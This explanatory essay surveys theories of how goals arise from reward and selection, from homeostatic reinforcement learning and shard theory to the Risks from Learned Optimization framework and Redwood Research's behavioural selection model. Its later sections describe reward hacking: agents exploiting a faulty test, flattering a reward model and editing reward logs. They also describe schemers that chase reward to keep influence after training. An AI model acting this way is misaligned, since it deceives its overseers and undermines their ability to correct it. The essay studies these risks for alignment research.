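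Built-in goals could include more than meeting needs such as hunger. In another of the grid worlds, agents could get food only from boxes and only in the second half of their lives, but the best reward function rewarded opening boxes from the start. The agents practiced on empty boxes, so they already knew how to open them when food became available. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between rewards for meeting needs and rewards for play or curiosity, because sex and childhood play are both only predictors of reproductive success, sex more directly than play. They also point out that children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. If they are right, the pianist may have enjoyed patterned sound from the start, just as she enjoyed milk.

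The experiments show that selection acting on limited learners can produce given goals that differ from fitness. They are weaker evidence about which goals evolution gave us, because the researchers chose the fitness function, the learner and the candidate rewards. Nature also has no fixed measure of fitness. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that when agents evolve together, each agent's fitness depends on how the others behave, so the best reward keeps changing and evolution has no clear point where it would settle. *Habitats* (2026) describes a search without a fixed fitness function. The search keeps a population of reward functions, each with its own trained agent, and tests every agent on every reward. A reward survives only if its own agent does best on it and also beats random behaviour. This is closer to how organisms compete in nature, although people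 still wrote the rule for survival.

### Reward as the reduction of a need

A search of this kind can explain why a reward function exists, but not why the same drink is worth more to an animal when it is thirsty. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that needs drive behaviour and that whatever reduces a need is rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin gave this idea a mathematical form and combined it with modern learning theory in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014).

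They describe the animal's internal state as a list of quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, such as glucose level, hydration and temperature. Each has a setpoint, h₁*, h₂* and so on, which is the level the animal acts to maintain. Drive measures how far the whole state is from its setpoints:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m control how steeply drive rises as the state gets worse. If both are 2, drive is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

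r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its drive is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Drinking one unit of water would leave deficits of 3 and 3 and lower the drive to about 4.24, for a reward of about 0.76. Eating one unit of food would leave deficits of 2 and 4 and lower the drive to about 4.47, for a reward of about 0.53, so drinking is more rewarding. If the animal were equally hungry but not thirsty, the same unit of water would push it past its setpoint and raise its drive from 3 to about 3.16, for a reward of about −0.16.

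Two familiar facts about wanting follow from the same arithmetic. Each drink is worth less than the one before: if the animal in the example keeps drinking, the rewards for successive units of water are 0.76, 0.64, 0.44 and 0.16. Hunger also makes water less rewarding, just as it makes a game of chess less enjoyable. If the animal had been short of 4 units of water but not hungry, the reward for the first unit would have been 1.

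Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal which maximises this reward thereby keeps its body stable, provided that it discounts the future. Discounting means multiplying a reward by γ, a number below 1, for each step of delay. For any course of action that ends at the setpoint, the rewards along the way mostly cancel, and the discounted total comes to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. The animal can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping the later drives small. Say an animal starts at 5 and can reach its setpoint in two steps, either through a drive of 2 or through a drive of 8. Without discounting both routes earn 5, because the second makes up for its dangerous detour with a larger recovery. With γ at 0.9, the first earns 4.8 and the second 4.2.

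Adding learning to Hull's theory answers several old objections to it. One is that animals often respond to a need before it arises. When experimenters gave rats a cue before injecting alcohol, which lowers body temperature, the drop in temperature faded over eight days. On the ninth day they gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. Hull's theory had trouble explaining why an animal would leave its setpoint when nothing was wrong. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, the agent learns to warm itself at the cue because this reduces its total deviation from the setpoint over the following hours.

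Another objection was that water delivered straight into the stomach quenches thirst but does not teach a thirsty animal to press a key, while animals work for saccharin, which meets no need. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates from taste and smell how much a drink or a meal will reduce drive, and computes the reward from that estimate before digestion. This is plausible, but it means that the animal learns from an estimate of need reduction, so anything that makes the estimate too high will be rewarding too. To account for overeating, Keramati and Gutkin also add a bonus for very tasty food that doesn't depend on need. An artificial agent can exploit the same weakness. According to *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), an agent in an earlier study gamed a reward for satiation by using a reset action.

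### Needs as limits

Hamidi and Deacon accept that several needs can feed into a single reward, as they do in the drive formula, but they object to treating a need as a quantity to maximise or minimise. An internal quantity such as temperature has lethal limits, and survival depends on staying within them. On this account, an animal that has met one need gains nothing by exceeding the requirement, and has no reason to sacrifice another need to do so.

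Their formal argument concerns the animal that gathers food while keeping its average risk of death under a limit, a goal that breaks the independence axiom. Such an animal may do best by varying its behaviour at random. With the earlier 5% limit, the best policy is to visit the distant field, which yields 10 units of food at 8% risk, on five days out of eight, chosen at random, and stay in the burrow on the others. This brings in an average of 6.25 units a day at an average risk of exactly 5%. No reward function can make this mixture better than both of its parts, because the average reward of a mixture always lies between the rewards of its options.

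The argument is valid, but it depends on the animal having a limit on average risk. A limit on the internal state does not cause the same problem. Juechems and Summerfield cite evidence that birds take more risks when foraging at dusk, when they need enough energy to survive a cold night. Suppose a bird needs 10 units of energy by nightfall and can choose between a patch that always yields 8 and one that yields 12 or 4 with equal probability. The bird should choose the risky patch, because the safe one means certain death. A reward of 1 for being alive in the morning is enough to produce that choice.

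However, the bird would choose wrongly if its reward were the reduction in ordinary distance from a setpoint of 10. The safe patch leaves it 2 units away, while the risky one leaves it either 2 units over or 6 units under, an average distance of 4. The bird would therefore eat at the safe patch and die in the night. Juechems and Summerfield think the setpoint theory accounts for the birds neatly, but it does so only if drive rises sharply at the threshold instead of growing evenly with distance. So the case for treating needs as limits looks good, at least for needs that can be fatal if unmet, but the case against a single reward is narrower than Hamidi and Deacon suggest.

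### Learned setpoints

The theory offers two explanations of how built-in needs, such as those for food and water, could lead to a goal as different as listening to Schubert. They differ on whether an acquired goal can be ultimate.

The older explanation is Hull's. A child learns that money buys food, and money takes on some of the food's value. Keramati and Gutkin keep this explanation, since standard learning algorithms transfer value from an outcome to whatever reliably precedes it. In the same way, the young pianist could come to value practice because it predicts praise. Her wish for praise might itself be a built-in need. In 2014 Keramati and Gutkin listed social rewards among the things they could not yet explain, because no known system regulated them. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) cites evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus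 track an animal's social state and signal it to dopamine neurons, much as they do for bodily needs.

Juechems and Summerfield make the bolder suggestion that people form new setpoints as they learn, for things like financial stability, professional status and moral worth, and that falling short of one drives behaviour just as dehydration does. On their account, a school student settles on becoming a lawyer and then acts to reduce the distance between her current position and a lawyer's, which gets her to study for her exams and affects how often she goes out with friends. She does not choose the career by comparing all the futures open to her and the rewards in each, because that would take an impossible amount of computation.

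A learned setpoint for playing would give the pianist a new ultimate goal. A week away from the piano would leave her in deficit, whether or not she expected praise for playing. If she had only learned that playing leads to praise, her playing would depend, at least at first, on expecting that praise.

The evidence for setpoints of this kind is suggestive at best. Juechems and Summerfield cite a study in which New York taxi drivers tended to go home once they had earned a fixed amount, even on busy days when they could have earned more by staying out. That fits a setpoint for money, but a daily earnings target could just as well be a rule of thumb for when to stop work, which would make it an instrumental goal.

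They also describe an experiment in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Pay depended on the number of whichever animal was scarcer, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned 2. People's choices reflected both the size of each offer and the current imbalance, and activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how much a choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. The brain can evidently represent distance from an abstract target. But the experimenters set the target and paid people to meet it, so the study can't show that anyone came to care about balanced zoos.

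A deeper difficulty is that setpoints imply satiation. If the pianist's setpoint is five evenings of music a week, a sixth should earn a negative reward, as water does for an animal that isn't thirsty. Some acquired goals may work this way, but others, such as wealth or knowledge, often seem not to. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that getting richer does not always dull the desire for money. A modeller can place the setpoint out of reach, but then more is always better, and the theory predicts much the same behaviour as a simple reward for money would. Physiologists can measure the temperature that a body defends, but nobody has a comparable way to measure a setpoint for moral worth, so the modeller can put it wherever the behaviour requires. Juechems and Summerfield do not think that setpoints explain everything, and they grant that people buy shoes on impulse and eat dessert when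 full simply because they like it.

### Where the setpoints come from

Defining reward as progress towards a setpoint explains where reward comes from, but not where the setpoint comes from. Juechems and Summerfield raise this objection to their own theory. They think it safe to assume that the setpoint for hydration is innate. But the obvious explanation for wanting to climb a mountain or become a lawyer, that people choose these goals for the reward they expect, is circular on this theory because the reward depends on already having the goal.

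Juechems and Summerfield offer two other possibilities. The first is that basic needs might generate simple goals, which generate more complex goals as means, and so on. That would explain instrumental goals, but even the goals at the top of such a hierarchy would still serve the basic needs. The second is that people pick up goals from friends and from advertising. This surely identifies the cause of many goals, but not the mechanism by which a friend's suggestion becomes a setpoint. Juechems and Summerfield say that they do not know how people compute their goals, and suspect that the process is partly arbitrary and tied to a person's sense of identity.

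Yoshida and colleagues see an advantage in giving a robot rewards based on its own internal state, which requires no external reward system. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) adds that the setpoints for that state are not arbitrary, because they concern what the agent needs to keep functioning. That may be true of a robot whose battery can run flat, but in a simulation a programmer decides what counts as functioning. Hamidi and Deacon make a similar complaint about programs with built-in curiosity, because they think engineers have merely replaced one human-designed objective with another.

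Hamidi and Deacon trace the origin of goals further back than the other work discussed here. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes reward as given, while homeostatic theories derive it from setpoints, which they attribute to evolution. Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution can't be the final explanation either, because natural selection needs organisms that already maintain and copy themselves. They conclude that an account of goals has to begin with the physical conditions that allow such organisms to exist.

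Hamidi and Deacon want a system whose activity preserves the conditions for its own existence, unlike a candle flame, which burns up the wax that sustains it. Their model is a hypothetical virus-like particle that needs no host. Its molecules speed up one another's production and also produce the building blocks of a shell, which forms around them and keeps them from dispersing or using up their materials. If the shell breaks, the reactions start again and rebuild it. Either process would exhaust itself alone, but together they sustain each other. Because the particle can succeed or fail at persisting, Hamidi and Deacon think it acts on its own behalf in a minimal sense, whether or not an observer describes it that way.

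This may explain how anything came to be good or bad for a physical system, a real question that homeostatic theories skip, but it is less convincing as an account of goals. Nothing in the particle represents an intact shell and steers towards it, so the particle has at most an ascribed goal. An explanation also doesn't fail just because it has preconditions of its own. Animals get thirsty because those that didn't died, and that is a good answer even if nobody knows how life began.

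Hamidi and Deacon mention one idea that could apply within a single life. Some neuroscientists have proposed that patterns of neural activity copy themselves across the brain with variations, and that the more successful ones spread. If some of those patterns were reward functions, a person could acquire new rewards much as a species does. Hamidi and Deacon say they have not shown how their self-maintaining process would start this evolution in the brain, and that their minimal notion of agency does not by itself account for human beings.

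## The view that reward builds goals without being the goal

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is "not the optimization target" for most agents that learn from it. Theories of built-in needs, by contrast, treat reward as something the animal is trying to get. On Turner's view, reward strengthens whatever in the agent led up to it, and the resulting goals are mostly about other things, such as juice, friends or tidy rooms.

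To test whether an agent pursues reward, Turner separates reward from whatever normally earns it. Suppose someone could either get the brain's reward signal without eating pizza or eat the pizza without getting the signal. An agent that reliably chooses reward in such cases is a reward optimiser, even if nothing inside it explicitly represents reward. Getting a lot of reward is not enough, since an agent that just loves pizza will also get a lot of reward.

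### What the update does

Turner had in mind a family of learning algorithms called policy-gradient methods. They adjust a neural network's settings, or weights, which together determine how likely it is to take each action. Write θ for the weights and π(a | s) for the probability of action a in situation s. The designer wants the average reward, J, to be as high as possible:

J = Σ π(a | s) r(a)

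The sum runs over the possible actions. Only π depends on the weights, so the slope of J with respect to the weights is

∇J = Σ r(a) ∇π(a | s) = Σ π(a | s) r(a) ∇log π(a | s)

The second step holds because the slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. The final expression is an average over the actions the policy takes, so the algorithm can estimate it by letting the agent act once and then changing the weights by

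Δθ = α × r × ∇log π(a | s)

where α is a small number called the step size. The rule goes back to work by Ronald Williams in 1992. *GRACE* (2025), a paper on language models, gives it in the same form, with a whole written response as the action.

Take a robot that is equally likely to put a wrapper in the bin or leave it on the floor. Its network gives each option a score, called a logit, and both scores start at 0. The robot bins the wrapper and the reward is 1, with a step size of 0.1. For two equally likely actions, the slope of the log-probability is 0.5 for the chosen action's logit and −0.5 for the other's, so the changes are

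0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = +0.05 and 0.1 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.05

The logits are now 0.1 apart, and the probability of binning a wrapper rises from 0.50 to 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1)), or about 0.525.

Reward entered this calculation only as a multiplier on the size of the change. A reward of 2 with a step size of 0.05 would have altered the robot in the same way. The robot did not have to perceive, predict or prefer the reward, and the change left it with only a slightly stronger tendency to bin wrappers. *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* compares the process to breeding dogs that sit on command, in which no dog receives a biscuit. The comparison is loose because training adjusts one network instead of replacing it with its offspring, but in the basic rule the reward does go to the algorithm, not the network.

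Most versions of the rule replace r with r − b, where b is a baseline, typically the algorithm's estimate of the reward in that situation. Subtracting the baseline makes individual updates less noisy without changing their average direction, but it does change the effect of any one reward. With a baseline of 0.5, a reward of 1 moves the robot's logits by only 0.025 each. A reward of 0, which previously changed nothing, now lowers the probability of the action from 0.50 to about 0.488.

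*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses a popular refinement called PPO, which also estimates the future reward, V(s), to expect from each situation. The credit for an action builds on the quantity

δ = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation)

With γ equal to 1, if the robot picks up a wrapper and V rises from 0.4 to 0.7, that action gets a credit of 0.3, even though no reward has arrived yet. A PPO system therefore contains a prediction of reward. It uses this prediction to train the policy, but the policy can choose actions without it.

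### From the update to the goal

Suppose a person rewards the robot by pressing a button each time it bins some rubbish. While the robot works, its network is processing information about wrappers, bins and the position of its arm, so the updates strengthen the links from seeing a wrapper to picking it up. Later the robot learns how the button works and could press it itself. But thoughts of pressing the button have played no part in the decisions that earned reward, so nothing yet inclines the robot to press it.

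A different robot might have binned the same wrappers because it expected the button to be pressed. The updates would then have strengthened that expectation's influence on its actions. Both robots behave identically in training and earn the same rewards, so the reward does not favour one over the other. Turner thought the first robot more likely, because a network early in training has no concept of reward. A robot that tidied up to keep the walls blue would also behave identically if the walls happened to be blue whenever it tidied, but nobody expects training to produce that robot.

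So the update rule shows that a trained agent need not want reward. Whether trained agents usually do depends on what was happening in the network just before the reward, which the rule doesn't specify. Turner had two more arguments for expecting goals other than reward.

Theorems guarantee that certain algorithms will find the policy with the most reward, but they typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. A real robot that did so would soon wreck itself, and a person can go through life without trying cocaine, however rewarding it would be.

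The other is a version of the stability argument about the pianist and the golf pill. A robot that cares about tidy rooms, and understands what the button does to it, can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rooms untidy, so it has a reason not to press it. As with the pill, this protects the robot only from changes it foresees. A robot that bumped into the button early in training would become more likely to press it again, so Turner recommended keeping the button out of reach until the robot can understand the consequences.

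### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, extended the argument into an account of human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from a research centre at Berkeley, gives a short example. Someone sees a friend smile, which activates the brain's reward circuits. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. Pope and Turner use the word "shard" for the resulting influence on later decisions, which becomes active in similar situations.

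The main example for this view is a baby who likes juice. The baby has an innate circuit that produces reward when the baby tastes sugar. This crude circuit contains no information about juice pouches. After the baby grabs a pouch and gets juice in its mouth, it becomes more likely to grab a pouch that it sees within reach. When it later crawls across the room to a pouch and drinks, it also becomes more likely to crawl towards pouches.

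Meanwhile the baby's brain is learning to predict its surroundings, and it comes to represent juice that is out of sight. The shard can now become active at the thought of a pouch in the next room, and the baby goes to look for it. The shard began as a reflex to grab, but it now steers the baby towards getting juice from many starting points, which makes it a goal in the ordinary sense. The goal is about juice because the perceptions and predictions that came before the reward were about juice, and the baby had no thoughts about its reward circuit for learning to strengthen.

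The baby will have other shards too, such as one for being near interesting adults. Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for plans, meaning that an active shard makes some plans more likely. In a simple version, each active shard adds to the logits of the plans it favors. Suppose that seeing a pouch adds 2 to the logit for grabbing the juice, and an adult's presence adds 1 to the logit for approaching the adult. The probability of going for the juice is then e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. If someone hides the pouch and the juice shard becomes inactive, the probability drops to about 0.27. A baby like this may keep changing direction as things come in and out of view.

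If the baby keeps changing direction, it gets neither juice nor company, so learning should favour plans that several shards support, such as drinking juice on an adult's lap. Pope and Turner expect planning to grow more coherent in this way. Turner has also suggested that in a reflective agent the shards might strike something like a bargain, after which the agent would act much as if it had a single utility function. This idea is very speculative. The theory does not specify how bids combine or how the planner works, and it isn't obvious what would hold a shard to a bargain once circumstances changed.

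On this theory, praise from the pianist's mother triggers reward, and the reward strengthens whatever came before it. That might include the thought that her mother would be pleased, but also sitting down at the piano after supper and listening for a phrase to sound right. By twenty-five, the influences that concern playing can lead her to play even when she expects no praise. This would neatly explain how an acquired goal can be ultimate, because the wish to play never had to be derived from the wish for praise.

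The baseline complicates this account. If the pianist's brain has come to expect a reward of 0.5 from an evening's playing and the praise stops, each evening she plays should make her a little less likely to play the next, as with the robot. Her love of playing will last only if something else, perhaps the sound, rewards it, or if the learning slows enough to preserve it. Shard theory is compatible with either, but does not predict which.

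### Claims about people and claims about AI

Pope and Turner assume that the parts of the human brain that produce complex behaviour begin with little specific content, that they learn by predicting what the senses will deliver, and that innate reward circuits train them further. Pope told AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research, that the genome does specify how these regions are structured at birth, but that the specification carries little information about behaviour.

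This view rests on an argument about what genes can specify. The brain learns concepts such as death, and their location probably varies from brain to brain, so a genome could hardly contain instructions for finding such a concept and attaching fear to it. It can much more easily specify a reaction to sweetness or pain and leave the rest to learning. The argument does not exclude subtler genetic influences, such as effects on how fast a person learns or how strongly each reward registers. Evidence that people partly inherit their values remains a challenge to the theory.

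*Shard Theory* (2024), an essay that compares the theory with psychology and neuroscience, raises a different doubt. The theory's emphasis on context fits conditioning, in which an animal learns to link a cue with food. But the theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain, which may make learned values less tied to particular contexts. Someone who becomes a vegetarian on principle changes her attitude to hundreds of dishes at once, including many she has never tasted, and past rewards for particular meals can't easily explain that.

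Pope also uses "human value" to mean more than a ranking of outcomes. He told AXRP that values show both in how people compare plans and in which plans occur to them. If asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think of the fire brigade, not of an explosion that would fling her body clear, though that would also get her out. If he is right, a theory of value formation has to explain why some options never come to mind, which a list of preferences would not reveal.

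On this view, training an AI with reward will similarly produce a system with many goals, each active only in some situations. Pope believes this partly because brains and language models both learn mostly by prediction and then receive a smaller amount of training from reward. He also thinks the best way to give an AI human values is to reproduce the process that forms them in people. He compares this to copying a painting. A photograph captures the colours more exactly, but a painter who copies it by hand may also reproduce the texture of the brushwork without having thought to measure it.

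The claim about humans could be wrong without the claim about AI being wrong, and vice versa. Even if people inherit much of what they value, a network that starts from random weights might still form shards, since it inherits nothing. The policy-gradient argument supports the AI claim much more directly than the human one. People often decide by imagining what each option would lead to, and a rule for strengthening past actions does not cover such decisions. This is awkward for the theory because humans are its main example of agents that learn from reward and end up wanting things other than reward.

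### Whether a trained agent can still come to pursue reward

The main objection to Turner comes from Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI. Branwen points out that a simple training rule can produce a complex policy, including one that models its situation and works out how to get reward.

The illustration is a game with two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A network with no memory and no input learns to pull the left lever if that one gives the reward. When the experimenter moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one, and further training corrects it only slowly. This network fits Turner's description. A second network is trained with the same rule, but it has a memory and receives its past rewards as an input, and the experimenter keeps switching the rewarded lever throughout training. This network changes levers after only a few failures, even if the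 experimenter has frozen its weights to prevent further learning.

A short calculation shows why it should wait for a few failures. Suppose the good lever pays 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and that the chance of a recent swap is 1%. Each failure is four times as likely on the bad lever, so after n failures in a row the odds that a swap has occurred are

(0.01 / 0.99) × 4ⁿ

These odds are about 0.65 after three failures and 2.6 after four, so a network that gets as much reward as possible will switch after the fourth. The training rule doesn't calculate these odds, but training can produce a network that behaves as if it calculates them.

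The example shows that a policy may pursue reward even if the training rule that produced it does not. Evolution doesn't plan ahead either, as Branwen notes, but it produced people who do. Once the network's weights are frozen, the reward used by the update rule is gone, and only a record of payments remains among the inputs. If someone fed the network a false record of payments from the left lever, it would keep pulling left while the right lever paid out. The network is therefore steered by a sign of reward. That is close enough to pursuing reward to count against Turner's view, although the game never offers the network a choice between reward and anything else it might care about.

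Branwen also argues that some algorithms pursue reward by design. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, explores possible continuations before each move and favours those with the best estimated result. Its reward is the result of the finished game. Turner agrees that an agent would be optimising reward if it searched every continuation to the end and compared the rewards. He does not think AlphaZero as a whole optimises reward, because much of its skill lies in a network that evaluates positions without playing them out. The disagreement is partly over wording. AlphaZero does search for wins, but it can consider only legal moves, so it never meets a case where it could get the reward without winning.

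A more worrying argument is that the variety of their training may lead large AI systems to pursue reward itself. In one small environment, many things go along with reward, such as reaching a red square or moving to the right. If one system is trained on mazes, sonnets and computer code, few of those coincidences hold across all the tasks, but working out what earns a high score and then doing it would succeed on every one. Turner has replied that each task also strengthens the skills and concerns specific to it, and that reward favours these just as much as score-seeking when both lead to the same actions. This is true, but they won't always lead to the same actions. If a system can pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it, caring about the score earns more reward than caring about working code, provided the system tries the exploit at least once.

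Turner's general response is that all this makes reward a possible goal, not the default one. An agent can come to want reward, and some people seem to, but this requires a specific explanation of how thoughts about pursuing reward arose and were strengthened. Such an explanation has become easier to give for language models. Turner originally doubted that an agent early in its training would think about reward at all. In 2025 he conceded that he had not accounted for pre-training, which gives a language model concepts of reward before it receives any, and that training on human feedback may well strengthen those concepts. Researchers have since begun to measure how much language models act on beliefs about what gets rewarded.

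The fact that an agent was trained with reward is not enough to conclude that it wants reward, and the objections do not refute this part of Turner's argument. His forecast that reward will be at most a minor goal is much less secure. It is most plausible for a network with a narrow task, no prior knowledge and no information about its rewards, unlike the most capable current systems.

### Attempts to make the theory testable

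Critics have complained from the start that shard theory makes few definite predictions. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* calls it a "dreadful problem" that the theory has no way to quantify its concepts, which makes explanations based on shards hard to disprove. The piece sketches a way to treat shards as players in a game, but only informally. If "shard" just means whatever reward has strengthened, every agent trained with reward has shards by definition. Turner himself has said that calling shard theory a theory may have been a mistake.

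Later mathematical work offers at least a way to describe how such parts might combine. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats an agent as a pool of subagents, each of which is a probability distribution over outcomes. It considers two ways of pooling them:

linear: P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + β₂P₂(o) + …

logarithmic: P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z

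The β's are weights, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see the difference, give the baby two equally weighted subagents and three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Juice subagent | Company subagent | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Juice alone | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.325 | 0.25 |
| Company alone | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.25 |
| Juice in company | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

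Logarithmic pooling favours the compromise because a low probability from either subagent lowers an outcome's pooled probability. Shards that add their bids to the logits produce the same kind of pooling, so an agent could arrive at compromises without any bargaining. But these formulas take the distributions and weights as inputs, so they don't explain how reward would have produced them.

The main experimental follow-up is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which Turner co-wrote. It examined the inside of a network that other researchers had trained with reward to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

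Shard theory suggests that the situation should determine whether the network goes to the cheese or the corner. The team took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two diverged, and predicted the network's choice from three distances. They were right 82.4% of the time, while always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they controlled for the number of steps to reach it. That looks more like an attraction triggered by nearby cheese than like route planning, for which only the steps should matter.

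Mini and colleagues then found eleven channels, out of 128 at one point in the network, whose activity marked the position of the cheese. When they replaced this activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. They could often send the network to a chosen spot, though not every spot, by altering one of 32,768 numbers. Moving the real cheese worked better than altering all eleven channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

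These results are good evidence that a network trained on one simple reward can represent something like a goal and pursue it only in some situations, but they are weaker evidence for shard theory in particular. The team studied the network only after training, so they did not observe reward building the attraction to cheese or to the corner. A single rule, such as "head for the corner unless cheese is close", would also fit much of the behaviour. And since the only way to get reward in the maze was to reach the cheese, the experiment could not test whether the network would have preferred the reward to the cheese.

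## The view that goals are whatever survived selection

Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet few people make descendants their main aim. They want food, sex, friends and the respect of their neighbours, and many use contraception. AI researchers often cite this as a precedent for training, which also keeps what does well and discards what doesn't. The selection view grew out of this comparison. It holds that an agent has its goals because selection kept them for the behaviour they produced. Shard theory explains a goal by what was active in the network just before a reward, whereas proponents of the selection view ask which goals would survive the whole process, whatever first produced them.

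### Learned objectives

The standard version of the comparison comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which separates what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues reserve "optimiser" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for good weights. If the network it produces also searches through plans in this way, the network is a second optimiser with its own objective. They call the training algorithm's objective the base objective and the network's the mesa-objective, with "mesa" coined as the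 opposite of "meta".

Programmers write the base objective, but the learned objective is whatever the training algorithm found that scored well on it. Suppose a network gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. A network that aims for doors and one that aims for red things earn the same reward. In a maze with a blue door and a red object, the second network would go to the object as skilfully as it used to go to doors.

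In these terms, evolution's base objective is roughly inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of its genes that an organism passes on, including through relatives it helps. Plants follow rules that served their ancestors well. Human brains can plan, so people can do things for their own purposes that none of their ancestors did, such as building computers. Deciding not to have children may be a case where those purposes conflict with fitness. Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can happen, but they don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny.

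Even if researchers found an objective inside a network, they might learn little from it about what the network would do. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates each plan's risk of a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. As the number of proposals grows, the system is more likely to find a plan that fools the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating. It does not start blackmailing the hospital's managers to avoid lawsuits. The inner objective only filters the plans that the language model proposes, so the system's behaviour depends on both the objective and the language model.

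### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a model of selection that doesn't require an inner search. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation in the AI that affects what it does. One pattern might make a robot grab rubbish that appears near the centre of its view. A pattern's influence is how much it affects the AI's actions. One could estimate this by removing the pattern and measuring how much the probabilities of those actions change. The model predicts that a pattern gains influence when it causes behaviour that increases its influence.

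Some patterns are motivations, meaning they favour whichever actions the AI expects to lead to a certain result. These are ascribed goals, and even "close every bracket you open" can be one.

The main example is a coding agent. Its reward on each task is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates the work. Mallen and Shlegeris draw the process as a causal graph. The agent's actions affect the test results and the reward model's score, which together determine the reward. The reward then determines how much influence the pattern behind those actions will have once developers deploy the AI. Further arrows lead from that influence to its consequences, such as long-term power or the stock example of a world with more paperclips. To judge how strongly selection will favor a motivation, one finds its target on the graph and asks whether pursuing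 that target would also increase the pattern's influence.

Training can strengthen a motivation even if its target doesn't cause selection. For example, an agent might want a high number in the file where developers log its rewards. If it can edit the file, it will, and the motivation will gain no influence because the training algorithm uses the original number. If it can't, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the logged number and the real reward, so training strengthens the motivation. Whether training strengthens a motivation can therefore depend on what the agent is able to do.

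Now suppose that a task has ten tests, one of them faulty because it demands a wrong answer, and that the reward model gives 3 points for good work and a fourth if the agent's report flatters the reader. Four motivations might then lead to these results:

| What the agent wants | Sound tests passed | Faulty test passed | Reward-model score | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To do what the developers intended | 9 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
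| A high reward | 9 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Paperclips in ten years' time | 9 | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| To pass every test and to please the reader | 9 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

### Three kinds of motivation that fit equally well

An agent that wants a high reward belongs to a family that Mallen calls fitness-seekers, which want selection itself or something that closely causes it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, from January 2026, distinguishes several members of the family. One wants reward for the whole task. Another cares only about the return on its present action, the total of later rewards that the algorithm credits to that action:

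G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If there is a single reward at the end of the task and γ is 1, every action has a return equal to that reward, and the two agents behave identically. A third agent wants to have influence after training, even if that means getting less reward. Developers could distinguish it from an agent that wants reward by credibly offering a high reward for doing something harmful. The agent that wants influence would refuse, while the agent that wants reward would accept, although it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away.

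The paperclip agent wants something that comes after selection on the graph. It can only make paperclips later if it still has influence then, so it pursues reward as a means of being selected. Writers on AI call such agents schemers. Almost any distant goal, including a benevolent one, could motivate an agent to do this, as long as the agent believes that being selected will help achieve it.

Redwood Research gives a reason to doubt that this motive would last. The agent needs some computation that makes it pursue reward only while doing so serves the paperclips. If the two never conflict in training, that computation makes no difference to the agent's behaviour, and it may disappear, leaving an agent that wants reward for its own sake. The argument depends on something that actively removes unused computation, such as a penalty on large weights. Otherwise the computation could remain.

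The last agent in the table has a mixture of narrow aims, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge. Each aim may be active only in certain situations, much like a shard. Varied training counts against a kludge, because an unfamiliar kind of task may not fit any of its aims. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case one narrow aim for each would be enough.

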